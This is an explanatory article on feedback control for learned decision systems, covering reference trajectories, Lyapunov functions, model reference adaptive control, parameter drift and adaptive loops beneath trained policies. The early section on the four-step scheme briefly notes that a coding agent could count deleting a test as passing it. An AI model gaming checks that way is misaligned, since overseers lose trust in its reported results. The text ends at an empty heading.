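# How reference trajectories and feedback control keep learned decision systems stable and predictable

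## Feedback, reference behaviour and stability

Feedback control keeps a system close to an intended behaviour. An instrument measures how far the system has strayed, and a controller pushes it back. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots work this way. Engineers now apply the method to decision systems that learn from data, including robot policies, adaptive autopilots and agents built on language models. The IEEE Conference on Decision and Control has run invited sessions on combining learning and control since 2016, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, count 182 papers in them. A learned system can do well in training and then drift from what its designers intended, because conditions change or because it goes on learning. Control engineers have been developing theory about drift for decades.

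### Plant, policy and closed loop

The plant is the system under control. For a drone holding a straight course in a crosswind, the plant is the airframe with its motors. Its state is the set of quantities (position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation) that, together with the wind and the motor commands, determine how it moves next. The action, which control engineers usually call the input, is whatever the controller can set, here the motor speeds. The policy is the rule that turns the state, or sensor readings of it, into an action. It can be a one-line formula or a neural network.

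Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, describe the same objects in a different notation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two notations. Reinforcement learning treats the next state as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the current state and action, while control theory usually writes it as a fixed function of the state and action and adds a disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

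Suppose a software agent spends a day migrating a company's billing code. Its state is the context: the instructions, the files it has read, the test results and its own earlier messages. Its actions are edits and commands, and the plant is the repository with the servers and services around it. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write this as a(n) = Φ(c(n)) and c(n+1) = ψ(c(n), a(n)). The model Φ turns the context c into an action a, and the rule ψ updates the context with the world's response. The drone's designer can use Newton's laws, but nobody has an equation for ψ. The context also shows only part of the world, since a colleague may have changed a file after the agent read it.

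A closed loop consists of a plant and a policy that affect each other. In open-loop control, the actions follow a fixed list that measurements don't change. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends open-loop control for highly repeatable plants and for manoeuvres too fast for a sensor to track. An agent that writes a forty-step plan and executes it without reading the test output is also running open loop, but with less justification.

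### The four-step scheme

Nearly every method for keeping a learned system on course is a version of one routine:

1. State a reference, meaning a description of the intended behaviour.
2. Measure the deviation from it.
3. Compute a correction from the deviation.
4. Apply the correction, then measure again.

For the drone, the reference is a line on the map. If the drone is two metres to the left of that line, that distance is the deviation, and the correction is a slight tilt to the right, which the motors apply. For the billing agent, the reference might be that all existing tests keep passing. If three tests fail, those failures are the deviation, and the correction is an instruction in the agent's context to fix them.

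The reference can take several forms:

- A reference trajectory gives the state that the system should occupy at each moment.
- A reference model is a simple simulated system whose response the real one should copy, such as an idealised aircraft that rolls smoothly to the commanded angle.
- Demonstrations are recordings of an expert at work, which the policy learns to reproduce.
- A reference policy is a trusted earlier policy, and training penalises the new one for departing from it.
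- An allowed band sets limits on a measured quantity and calls for a correction only outside them.

Some corrections act while the system runs and others only during training. Amo Alonso and Pavone count both as feedback. A training update slowly corrects the model's weights, while a runtime correction changes the model's state at that moment.

A loop that works well can still do harm at step 2. *Physical AI* gives an example of regulating the wrong variable well, in which a robot arm may hold its position precisely but damage a fragile object because no sensor measures the contact force. The billing agent has the same weakness if deleting a test counts as passing it.

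### A worked example

The smallest useful plant has a single number for its state:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the state, u the action and t the time step. Left alone, the state grows by 10% per step, rather as a balanced stick falls faster the further it leans. Suppose a designer has worked out a reference r(t) and a list of planned actions p(t) that would produce it exactly, so that r(t+1) = 1.1 r(t) + p(t). The tracking error is e(t) = x(t) − r(t). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

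e(t+1) = 1.1 e(t) + [u(t) − p(t)]

Under the fixed plan the bracket is zero, so the error grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step. An initial error of 0.01 becomes about 1.17 after 50 steps, since 1.1 to the power 50 is about 117. The error grows this much even though the plan is perfect and no gust or bug disturbs the system.

Adding a correction of −0.6 times the error e(t) to the planned action gives e(t+1) = 1.1 e(t) − 0.6 e(t) = 0.5 e(t). The error halves at every step and is about 0.00001 after ten steps.

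The number 0.6 is the gain. The error shrinks only if the gain is between 0.1 and 2.1. At 2.2 the multiplier is −1.1, so the error changes sign at each step and grows as fast as it did with no correction.

Delay narrows the range of gains that keep the system stable. If the controller uses a measurement one step old, the gain must be between 0.1 and 1. With a measurement two steps old, the upper limit drops to about 0.59, and the gain of 0.6 that worked well before now produces an oscillation that grows by roughly 0.4% per step. Delay matters for learned policies because a large network takes time to compute an action.

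If a disturbance pushes the state by up to w at every step, the error with gain 0.6 and no delay satisfies |e(t)| ≤ 0.5^t |e(0)| + 2w. The effect of the starting error dies away, leaving an error of at most 2w while the disturbance continues. Control theorists call a bound of this form input-to-state stability. A steady push of 0.01, for example, holds the error at 0.02 indefinitely. The usual remedy is integral action, which accumulates the error over time and adds to the correction until it cancels the push.

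Sensor noise also limits feedback control. In a standard linear loop, one transfer function gives the share of an output disturbance that remains, and another gives the share of sensor noise that gets through. *Physical AI* shows that the two add up to one at every frequency, so a loop that removes nine tenths of a disturbance at a given frequency may let through nine tenths of the noise at that frequency.

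### Lyapunov functions and exponential stability

A Lyapunov function is a quantity, comparable to stored energy, used to prove that a system is stable. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises from one step to the next. These properties guarantee that a system starting near the target stays near it. If the function strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the system also converges to the target.

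For the example, we can use V = e². With the correction, V(t+1) − V(t) = 0.25 e(t)² − e(t)² = −0.75 e(t)², which is negative unless the error is zero.

| Step | Error, fixed plan | V × 1,000,000, fixed plan | Error, with correction | V × 1,000,000, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 100 | 0.01000 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.0110 | 121 | 0.00500 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.0121 | 146 | 0.00250 | 6.25 |
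| 3 | 0.0133 | 177 | 0.00125 | 1.56 |

Nobody needs this machinery for one number. It pays off when the state has dozens of components and the equations have no solution that anyone can write down, because the check involves only a single step. For linear systems the check reduces to a matrix inequality, which in this example is just 0.5² − 1 < 0. Outside the linear case there is no general recipe, and Vernade and colleagues describe the search for a suitable function as hard work that takes skill and experience. (A Lyapunov exponent is something else: the average rate at which two nearly identical runs separate or converge.)

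Exponential stability also requires the error to shrink at a minimum rate, so that |e(t)| ≤ C ρ^t |e(0)| for some constant C and some ρ below 1. In the example, C is 1 and ρ is 0.5. A larger C allows the error to rise before it falls. With the one-step delay and no earlier error on record, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.011 before it starts to shrink.

Such a guarantee often holds only near the target. Suppose the motors can supply a correction of at most 0.05 per step. At an error of 0.5, the plant adds 0.05 per step and the largest correction removes 0.05, so the error stays constant. Any larger error keeps growing, whatever the gain.

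### Stable, safe and predictable

Stability, safety and predictability are different properties, though people often use the words interchangeably. A system is stable if deviations from its reference shrink, safe if it never enters a forbidden state, and predictable if an observer can forecast its actions.

A system can be within its permitted region and still be unable to stay there. A drone one metre from a wall and closing at ten metres per second has not touched anything yet, but no motor command can prevent the collision. Schoellig and colleagues therefore base safety on a forward invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If the whole set lies within the permitted region, a system that starts in the set stays safe.

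A stable system is not necessarily safe or predictable. Suppose the controller in the worked example picks a random gain between 0.3 and 0.9 at each step. The error then shrinks to between 0.8 and 0.2 of its previous size, so V falls at every step. But the largest possible correction is three times the smallest, and an observer cannot predict where in that range the next one will fall. A drone that used this controller to return to its course would also hit a chimney that stood in the way.

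A system can be safe without being stable or predictable. For example, a drone might pick random headings over a fenced field while a filter replaces any command that would take it across the fence. The drone stays inside the field, but it never settles, and its next heading is unpredictable.

The fixed plan is predictable but not stable. Anyone with the list can name all fifty actions in advance, but the error grows 117-fold and eventually exceeds any limit. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) make the general point in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* that being able to predict a system does not translate directly into being able to control it.

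Stability and safety do overlap. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), an asymptotically stable set (one that nearby states stay close to and converge on) is always forward invariant. In the worked example with gain 0.6, an error that starts at 0.01 cannot exceed 0.01, so if the forbidden states begin at 0.02, the stability proof also proves safety. This argument does not cover the chimney, which stands inside the region that the drone crosses on its way back.

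*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) argues that finite experiments can expose failures but cannot prove forward invariance. That seems right by definition, though a thousand flights without a failure are still useful evidence. The paper also argues that penalising unsafe behaviour during training does not guarantee safety, because the unsafe action remains available and a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty.

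Predictability depends on the observer as well as the system. For example, someone with the random seed could forecast a randomised controller's actions exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines two grades of predictability for an agent in a new situation. The agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

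In their example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments and must now choose between them for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. They construct two internal models that fit every past observation equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%; in the other, the first succeeds 80% of the time and the second 40%. Watching the AI in the old setting therefore can't show which treatment it will choose in the new one.

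Predictable behaviour is not always good. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) measures how widely a software agent spreads its choices over types of action. A narrow spread may indicate focus or rigidity, and a wide spread may indicate useful exploration or instability.

### What learning complicates

Every step of the worked example used the multiplier 0.6, but no one can read such a multiplier from the parameters of a learned policy. Amo Alonso and Pavone say modern generative models have between a billion and a trillion parameters. Engineers can train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function, but the Lyapunov inequalities must hold at every state in the region, including those between the training samples.

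Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, an established method, computes the largest safe set on a grid of states, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, and the twelve that describe a drone's position, tilt and their rates of change need 10^24. Model-free reinforcement learning learns a policy without a model of the plant, and Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic" in their comparison of method families.

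The controller may also change during use. If an update raises the gain from 0.6 to 2.2, a loop that reduced its error now amplifies it, and the stability proof for 0.6 no longer applies. Adaptive control, the field that designs controllers to adjust their own parameters, addresses this by deriving the adjustment rule and the stability proof together.

Feedback also limits the error when the real system differs from the one assumed in training. Suppose the designer computed the plan for a growth factor of 1.1, but the real factor is 1.2 and the reference is a constant 1. Even if the system starts exactly on the reference, the fixed plan leaves it off by 2.6 after ten steps. With the feedback correction, the error settles at 0.25. This gain keeps the loop stable for real growth factors from 1.1 up to 1.6, above which the loop diverges.

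A policy trained on demonstrations is also prone to compounding error. Each small mistake leads to states the expert never visited, where the policy has no example of how to get back.

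## Making an adaptive controller follow a reference model

A fixed gain works only for a limited range of plants. In the worked example, the gain of 0.6 kept the loop stable only for growth factors up to 1.6. If the plant can leave that range, the controller has to change its gains while it runs. Model reference adaptive control runs a reference model alongside the plant and gives both the same command. An update law then uses the tracking error between them to adjust the controller's parameters.

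MathWorks' *Model Reference Adaptive Control*, the documentation for a commercial software block, distinguishes direct from indirect schemes. A direct scheme adjusts the controller gains, while an indirect scheme estimates the plant's parameters and computes the gains from those estimates. The direct scheme has the shorter derivation.

### Choosing the reference model

Take the plant dx/dt = a x + u, where a is an unknown constant. If a is 1, the state multiplies by about 2.7 every second when nothing acts on it. A suitable reference model is

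dxₘ/dt = −aₘ xₘ + aₘ r

where r is the command and aₘ is a positive number that sets the speed. The model closes 95% of the gap to a constant command in about 3/aₘ seconds, or 1.5 seconds when aₘ is 2.

Some fixed set of gains must make the plant behave exactly like the model. A designer who knew the value of a could choose u = −θ* x + aₘ r with θ* = a + aₘ, and substituting this input into the plant's equation would give the model's equation. For plants with several states, Annaswamy and Fradkov call this requirement the matching conditions. It can fail when the model demands something the input cannot change. For example, a motor on a cart changes the cart's velocity, but no gain can make the cart's position change at any rate other than its velocity. The designer must also know the sign of the input's effect, because with the wrong sign every adjustment makes the error worse.

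A fast model needs strong actuators. Suppose a is 1 and the command reverses from −1 to +1 while the plant is at −1. The ideal controller starts with an action of a + 2aₘ, which is 5 when aₘ is 2 and 21 when aₘ is 10. An actuator limited to 5 can deliver the first action but not the second.

### Saturation and reference governors

Now suppose the limit is 3. The controller requests 5 but the actuator delivers only 3, so the plant starts to move at 2 units per second while the model moves at 4. This creates a tracking error even though θ is correct. A typical update law responds as if the gain were wrong and raises θ, which increases the request that the actuator already can't meet.

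As in the earlier example with a limited correction, the controller cannot bring the state back once it goes beyond 3 in either direction. Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) note more generally, in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, that saturation rules out global stability for plants that are unstable on their own.

A reference governor avoids the problem by replacing the command r with a modified command v before it reaches the controller. At each moment, the governor predicts how the loop would respond if v stayed constant from then on, and it picks the value of v closest to r for which the predicted response stays within every limit.

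For the tuned controller u = −3x + 2v with a limit of 3, the governor must keep v at or below 1.5 + 1.5x. At x = −1, the highest permitted v is 0. This limit rises with x, and the governor passes the full command of 1 once x reaches −1/3, after about 0.29 seconds. The plant moves exactly as it would under plain saturation, because the actuator applies 3 in both cases. But the reference model also receives v, so it slows down with the plant, the tracking error stays at zero and θ does not change. A governor can also enforce limits on the state, such as a maximum angle, which clipping the action cannot do.

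The prediction is the weak point because it requires a model of the closed loop, and the plant's parameter a is unknown. A governor that must work for every plausible value of a cuts the command more than necessary. The stability proof by Gaudio and colleagues has a related restriction, since it covers only commands up to a certain size. That size increases with the actuator limits and decreases with uncertainty about the plant.

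### The MIT rule

Whitaker, Yamron and Kezer published the first widely known update law at MIT in 1958, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) puts it at the start of its timeline of adaptive control. The MIT rule is gradient descent on the squared tracking error:

dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

Here e is the tracking error, γ is the adaptation rate, and the derivative ∂e/∂θ measures how strongly the error depends on the parameter θ. In practice the designer has to approximate this derivative because it depends on the unknown plant.

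The rule can go unstable on a very simple problem. Let the plant be y″ + y′ + y = k u, with only the strength k unknown, and let the model be the same equation with output yₘ, input r and strength 1. The controller is u = θ r. For this plant the error's dependence on θ is proportional to yₘ, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ e yₘ. If k happens to be 1 and the model has settled at a constant command r, the error obeys

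e‴ + e″ + e′ + γ r² e = 0

Its solutions decay only if γr² is less than 1. For the same plant and an adaptation rate of γ = 0.5, a command of 1 is therefore safe, but a command of 2 produces an oscillation that grows without limit.

Lag causes this because the plant takes a second or two to respond to a change in θ, and meanwhile θ keeps adjusting to an out-of-date error and overshoots. Annaswamy and Fradkov likewise single out phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Dydek (2007) recounts in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* that early adaptive autopilots flew without proven stability, including the one on the X-15 research aircraft that crashed in 1967.

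### Deriving the update law from a Lyapunov function

During the 1960s, several researchers reversed the design process by choosing a Lyapunov function first and then looking for an update law that would make it decrease.

Return to the plant dx/dt = a x + u, with the controller u = −θ x + aₘ r. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives the error equation

de/dt = −aₘ e − (θ − θ*) x

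The first term shrinks the error. The second comes from the wrong parameter and can have either sign. A candidate Lyapunov function counts both kinds of error:

V = e²/2 + (θ − θ*)²/(2γ)

Differentiating it gives

dV/dt = −aₘ e² − (θ − θ*) e x + (θ − θ*)(dθ/dt)/γ

Nobody knows θ*, so the controller can't compute the last two terms. It can make them cancel, though, by using the update law

dθ/dt = γ e x

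which leaves dV/dt = −aₘ e². The law needs only the measured error and the measured state.

For this plant, the MIT rule leads to almost the same formula as the Lyapunov law. The only difference is that the MIT rule multiplies e by a filtered copy of x, which lags behind the true x, whereas the Lyapunov law uses x itself.

For example, let a = 1, aₘ = 2 and γ = 2, so θ* = 3. If θ = 0, x = 0.8 and xₘ = 0.5, then e = 0.3, V = 0.045 + 2.25 = 2.295, and dV/dt = −2 × 0.09 = −0.18.

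Calculating the two terms of dV/dt separately gives the same answer. The error equation gives de/dt = −0.6 + 2.4 = 1.8, which contributes 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54. The update law gives dθ/dt = 0.48, which contributes −3 × 0.48 / 2 = −0.72. The sum is −0.18.

So the tracking error is currently growing at 1.8 per second, even though V is falling. This is consistent with the guarantee. Since V never exceeds 2.295, the error can never exceed the square root of 4.59, or about 2.14, which is about seven times its present size. The integral of e² over all future time is at most 2.295/2, or about 1.15. If the command is bounded, the error's rate of change is bounded too, and because the integral is finite, the error must converge to zero.

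### Good tracking with the wrong parameter

The formula for dV/dt contains e but not θ − θ*. Once e reaches zero, V stops falling and θ stops changing, even if θ does not equal θ*.

With a command of zero and the model at rest, one can work out where θ ends up. The quantity (θ − 1)² + 2x² stays constant for the example's values. Starting from θ = 0 with different initial states gives:

| Initial x | Largest x reached | Final x | Final θ (ideal value 3) |
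|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 2.22 |
| 1.0 | 1.22 | 0 | 2.73 |
| 2.0 | 2.12 | 0 | 4.00 |

In every row, tracking eventually becomes perfect but θ remains wrong. The error in θ matters as soon as the command changes. With θ at 2.22, a new command of 1 sends the plant toward 1.64 until further adaptation corrects it. The transient can also be large, as in the first row, where a deviation of 0.1 grows sevenfold before the controller contains it.

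For θ to reach its true value, the signals have to keep supplying information about it, a condition called persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters. This vector is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that the integral of φφᵀ over every window of length T is at least α times the identity matrix. In the example, φ is just x, and any constant non-zero command satisfies the condition.

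A constant command is not enough to determine two unknown parameters. Suppose the gain on the command is also adjustable, so that u = −θx + kr. With a = 1 and a constant command of 1, the plant settles at k/(θ − 1). The (θ, k) pairs (3, 2), (5, 4) and (11, 10) all bring it to the target of 1, so the settled response gives no basis for choosing among them. A sine wave command would distinguish them, because the plant would have to match the reference model's response in both size and delay.

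Exciting the plant helps the controller learn about it but also disturbs it, which is unwelcome in an aircraft carrying passengers. In 1960 Feldbaum described this trade-off as dual control, in which an action has to both probe the system and keep it under control. Annaswamy and Fradkov conclude that real-time controllers should secure stability first and treat learning as a bonus. That seems sensible for an autopilot, but it means good tracking is weak evidence that the controller has learned the plant.

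### The Rohrs counterexample

The Lyapunov proof assumes that the plant has exactly the stated form. Real plants are subject to disturbances and also have fast dynamics that designers leave out of the model, such as the bending of a wing or the lag of a valve. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) showed in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that when such dynamics are present, either a reference signal at the wrong frequency or a persistent disturbance could destabilise the standard adaptive laws.

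*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) presents corrected versions of the group's first simulations. The plant has a slow first-order part, which the controller is designed for, and a pair of well-damped modes about fifteen times faster, which the design ignores. The controller adjusts a feedback gain and a command gain.

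| Command | Disturbance on the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | output settles with an error for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the loop delays a signal by half a cycle, so a correction arrives in step with the error it should cancel. The adaptation raises the effective gain at that frequency until the loop amplifies the oscillation. A second mechanism works at any frequency. The update law multiplies the error by a measured signal, and if both contain the same sine wave, the product usually has a non-zero average. Integrating that average moves the parameter steadily in one direction.

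The 1982 paper concluded that engineers could not use any of the algorithms with confidence. But in the journal version of the 1983 report, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accepted the algorithms where a backup controller or another safeguard could guarantee stability.

Karl Johan Åström disputed the diagnosis in a commentary printed with the journal version. He blamed the constant command, which determines only one of the two parameters and lets the pair drift along a curve. He argued that a sufficiently strong low-frequency sine wave in the command would remove the difficulty, and that when the command carries too little information, the controller can add a perturbation or switch adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps but denied that it is a complete solution, because the sine waves that destabilised their loop also count as excitation by the usual measure.

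Annaswamy and Fradkov report a later proof that, for plants with fully measured states and bounded disturbances, all signals stay bounded if the reference signal's excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. For some plants and disturbances, however, some weaker reference signals let the adaptive parameter grow without bound. Excitation can therefore keep the system stable, but the designer has to know how large the disturbances are and be free to choose the reference signal.

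### Parameter drift and its remedies

The scalar plant shows how drift happens. Add a constant push d, so that dx/dt = a x + u + d, and hold the command at zero. The error then equals x, and the update law becomes dθ/dt = γ x². The right-hand side is never negative, so θ can only rise. The state settles near d/(θ − a), and after the initial transient

(θ − a)³ ≈ 3 γ d² t

With a = 1, γ = 2 and d = 0.1, θ grows from about 5 after 1,000 seconds to about 40 after a million. The tracking error falls from 0.026 to 0.0026 over the same period, so an operator who watches only that error would think the controller is improving.

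If the controller acts on measurements that are 0.05 seconds old, the loop becomes unstable once θ passes about 31. A push of 0.1 takes about five days to raise θ that far, and a push of 1 takes about 73 minutes. The time to failure is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the size of the push, a relation that Rohrs and colleagues also report.

Drift can also cause failures that come and go, a pattern control engineers call bursting. In a 1985 example by Anderson, retold by Annaswamy and Fradkov, the parameter drifts until the loop starts to oscillate. The oscillation provides enough information to correct the parameter, so the output settles and the drift can begin again.

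One remedy is a dead zone, which stops adaptation while the error is small. With a disturbance no larger than d₀, V is certain to fall only while |e| exceeds d₀/aₘ, so that is the natural threshold. In the example, a disturbance bound of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.05, and θ stops rising at 3. The designer has to know the bound, because a larger disturbance restarts the drift, while too wide a zone prevents the controller from adapting to real changes in the plant.

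Projection confines the parameter to a range fixed in advance. If the designer knows that a lies between −1 and 2, then θ* lies between 1 and 4, and the controller can discard any update that would take θ outside that range. Because θ* is inside the range, discarding such an update never makes V larger than it would otherwise be. The drifting parameter stops at 4, far below the danger point of 31. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants with fully measured states. But if the true parameter lies outside the range, the tracking proof no longer applies.

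Leakage adds a term that continually pulls θ toward zero, as in dθ/dt = γ e x − σ θ. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare corrections of this kind to regularisation in machine learning, which penalises large weights. The pull acts even when there is no disturbance. In that case, with σ = 0.02, it lowers θ to 1, the edge of stability, and leaves a permanent error of 0.1, whereas the plain law would bring the error to zero. MathWorks also offers a variant, e-modification, that scales the pull by the size of the error, so that it fades as tracking improves.

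For the constant push of 0.1, the long-run results are:

| Update law | θ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | grows without limit | falls toward 0, until delay destabilises the loop |
| Dead zone, threshold 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Projection, upper limit 4 | 4.0 | 0.033 |
| Leakage, σ = 0.02 | 1.75 | 0.13 |

Projection does best here, but only because the example provides a good range for a. All three remedies bound the parameter, but none establishes how much delay or hidden dynamics the loop can tolerate. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, notes that finding practically meaningful stability margins remained an open problem after the work of the early 1980s, and proposes a solution.

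### Adapting within limits on magnitude and rate

A hard limit on the action prevents some of the damage from a bad parameter. If the plant is stable on its own, a bounded action keeps its state bounded however θ changes. But saturation also corrupts the tracking error that drives the adaptation, so the update law has to account for it.

The controller knows what it requested and what the limiter passed on. Call the difference Δ, the delivered action minus the requested one. It enters the error equation as a known disturbance, and a small simulation can compute its effect:

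deₐ/dt = −aₘ eₐ + Δ

Subtracting eₐ from e leaves the part of the error that saturation did not cause. If the update law uses this corrected error, the Lyapunov argument still holds, but it bounds only the parameter and the corrected error, not e itself. For an unstable plant, the designer must separately prove that the state stays in a region from which the actuator can recover it.

Actuators can also move only so fast. These rate limits can cause oscillations between a pilot and an aircraft, and Gaudio and colleagues cite crashes during the development of the Saab Gripen as examples. Their controller filters the requested action to limit both its size and its rate of change. The filter adds lag, so the simple update law is no longer enough, and they derive a more complex one.

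The correction to the update law was tested on a simulated F-16 that had lost 75% of its total pitching-moment coefficient, with an elevator limited to 25 degrees of deflection and 60 degrees per second. The pitch command changed every two seconds, and a fixed controller was too slow to settle between changes. An adaptive controller without limits recovered the desired response but needed elevator speeds above 200 degrees per second. With the limits enforced, the adaptive loop went unstable without the correction and stayed stable with it. The corrected controller's accumulated deviation from the unlimited response was about half that of the fixed controller. These are simulations of particular failures, but they isolate the effect of the correction well because the two limited adaptive controllers differ only in how they account for saturation.

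### When a neural network represents the unknown part

The unknown part of a plant is often a whole function. Suppose dx/dt = a x + f(x) + u, where f might be an unmeasured aerodynamic force. The controller can approximate f by a weighted sum of fixed features, wᵀφ(x), and subtract the current estimate from its action. It adapts the weights with the same kind of law, dw/dt = γ e φ(x). The features might be bell-shaped bumps spread over the range of x, or the last hidden layer of a network whose earlier layers stay fixed.

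No finite set of features reproduces f exactly. Call the leftover ε(x) and suppose that it never exceeds ε₀. The Lyapunov calculation now gives

dV/dt = −aₘ e² + e ε(x)

This is negative only while |e| is larger than ε₀/aₘ. The error is no longer guaranteed to vanish, but its long-run root-mean-square value is at most ε₀/aₘ, or 0.05 for ε₀ = 0.1 and aₘ = 2. The leftover also acts on the weights as a persistent disturbance, so they can drift even in calm conditions. A dead zone, projection or leakage is therefore a standard part of the design.

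The bound ε₀ holds only where the features cover the state. Bell-shaped features fade to zero outside their range, and MathWorks warns that placing them requires prior knowledge of where the system will operate. The designer has to prove that the state stays inside the covered region, using an error bound that is valid only inside it. Designers usually do this by starting the state well within the region and showing that the largest possible transient stays inside. Persistent excitation also becomes harder to achieve, because with 100 weights the state has to visit enough different places in every time window to determine all 100 values.

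Stability is also harder to prove when the hidden layers adapt. The cancellation in the Lyapunov proof requires the error to be linear in the unknown parameters, but the error depends nonlinearly on the hidden weights. Annaswamy and Fradkov found that most published designs adapt only the output layer, and that very few of those that also adapt the hidden layers come with a proof.

They also describe a problem that they considered open in 2021. Engineers train a network controller thoroughly for one set of plant parameters, and then the plant changes unexpectedly. The trained weights may be badly wrong for the changed plant, which in their view makes the loop highly prone to bursting.

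## Correcting a trained policy when the real system differs from the training model

Engineers usually train a policy in simulation, and the real system never quite matches the simulator. A delivery drone may carry a heavier parcel than any in its training, or chip a propeller in flight, and retraining takes too long to help. A faster remedy is to freeze the policy and use the model it trained on as the reference model. An inner loop then adjusts the policy's actions so that the real system responds as the training model would have.

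Suppose the training model is dx/dt = x + u and the policy is u = −3x + 2r, where r is the command. Together they give dx/dt = −2x + 2r, which settles at r. If the real actuator delivers only half of each action, the same policy gives dx/dt = −0.5x + r. A command of 1 then takes the system to 2, four times more slowly. If the actuator delivers a third or less of each action, the system never settles. An inner loop that doubled every action would correct the half-strength case exactly, but the factor of two has to be estimated while the system is running.

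### An adaptive loop beneath the policy

Guha and Annaswamy (2021), in *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL*, combine model reference adaptive control with reinforcement learning. Their controller runs the training model as a live simulation beside the real system and repeats five steps:

1. Give the simulated state to the policy, which returns an action u_r, and advance the simulation with that action.
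2. Measure the real state and subtract the simulated state to get the tracking error e.
3. Add feedback on the error to the policy's action. In the scalar example this could be ξ = u_r − 3e.
4. Send the real system the action u = K x + k ξ, where K and k are adjustable gains.
5. Update both gains with the Lyapunov-based law from the previous section.

For the half-strength actuator, the ideal gains are K = 0 and k = 2. With these gains, the error obeys de/dt = −2e whatever the policy does.

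The policy receives only the simulated state, so if a gust throws the drone off course, the policy continues the simulated flight instead of planning a new approach. The inner loop has to bring the drone back to the simulated path.

Guha and Annaswamy prove that all signals stay bounded and that the tracking error converges to zero from any starting state. Besides the matching conditions and the known actuator sign from the previous section, the proof requires that the policy work on the training model and that the unknown parameters multiply known functions of the state.

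Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of adaptive control and reinforcement learning for real-time control and learning*, extend the design to a broader class of systems and call it AC-RL. Their update law adds a form of momentum, and for plants with a single input they prove that persistent excitation makes the parameter estimates converge to their true values. If the known functions leave a bounded remainder, a modified law keeps the error bounded. This law resembles the leakage described earlier and has a similar drawback, because its error bound depends on the size of the true parameters and so may not shrink to zero when the remainder does.

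The inner loop also needs spare actuator capacity. It must double its commands to a half-strength motor, which is impossible if the policy already uses more than half of the motor's range. A version of AC-RL for limited actuators uses the saturation correction from the previous section. For a plant unstable on its own, the guarantee covers only a bounded region of starting states, and the error bound grows with the accumulated action the limiter removes.

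### Landing a damaged quadrotor

Both papers test their designs on a simulated quadrotor that must land on a moving platform. In the AC-RL version, a landing counts only if, within ten seconds, the quadrotor is nearly level, nearly at rest, and within 5 centimetres of the platform vertically and 25 centimetres horizontally. The policy was trained on an undamaged quadrotor with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

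In one test, the mass, arm length and moments of inertia varied by up to 25% from their training values. The policy alone landed in 48% of trials and AC-RL in 82%. A policy trained on many simulators with different parameters (domain randomisation) landed in 75%. A meta-learned policy, which uses a learned rule to update itself during operation, did best, at 88%.

The order changed when one propeller suddenly lost thrust:

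| Thrust lost | Policy alone | Meta-learned policy | AC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The meta-learner had trained on the 25% parameter variations used in the first test, but never on a failing propeller. AC-RL had trained on neither. This is good evidence that learned adaptation can outperform AC-RL on changes it was trained on and do much worse than AC-RL on others, though it comes from one task and one meta-learning method.

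The trained policy still contributes a great deal. Annaswamy and colleagues compared average costs with the cost of the original policy on an undamaged quadrotor. Under the 25% variations, AC-RL did 40% worse than that benchmark, while adaptive control without the policy did 115% worse.

The convergence proof for AC-RL does not guarantee that the quadrotor will land. When one propeller lost half its thrust, AC-RL still failed in 46% of trials. The proof does not limit how long convergence can take, and the task allows ten seconds. The proof also does not strictly cover the test, because the inner loop relied on a linearised model and the simulated quadrotor had nonlinear dynamics.

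In the earlier MRAC-RL experiments, a 50% thrust loss pushed the policy's flight path an average of 0.47 metres from the undamaged path. The inner loop cut this to 0.04 metres, but only 47% of landings with it succeeded, so staying close to the path on average was evidently not enough to ensure a successful landing.

### L1 adaptive augmentation

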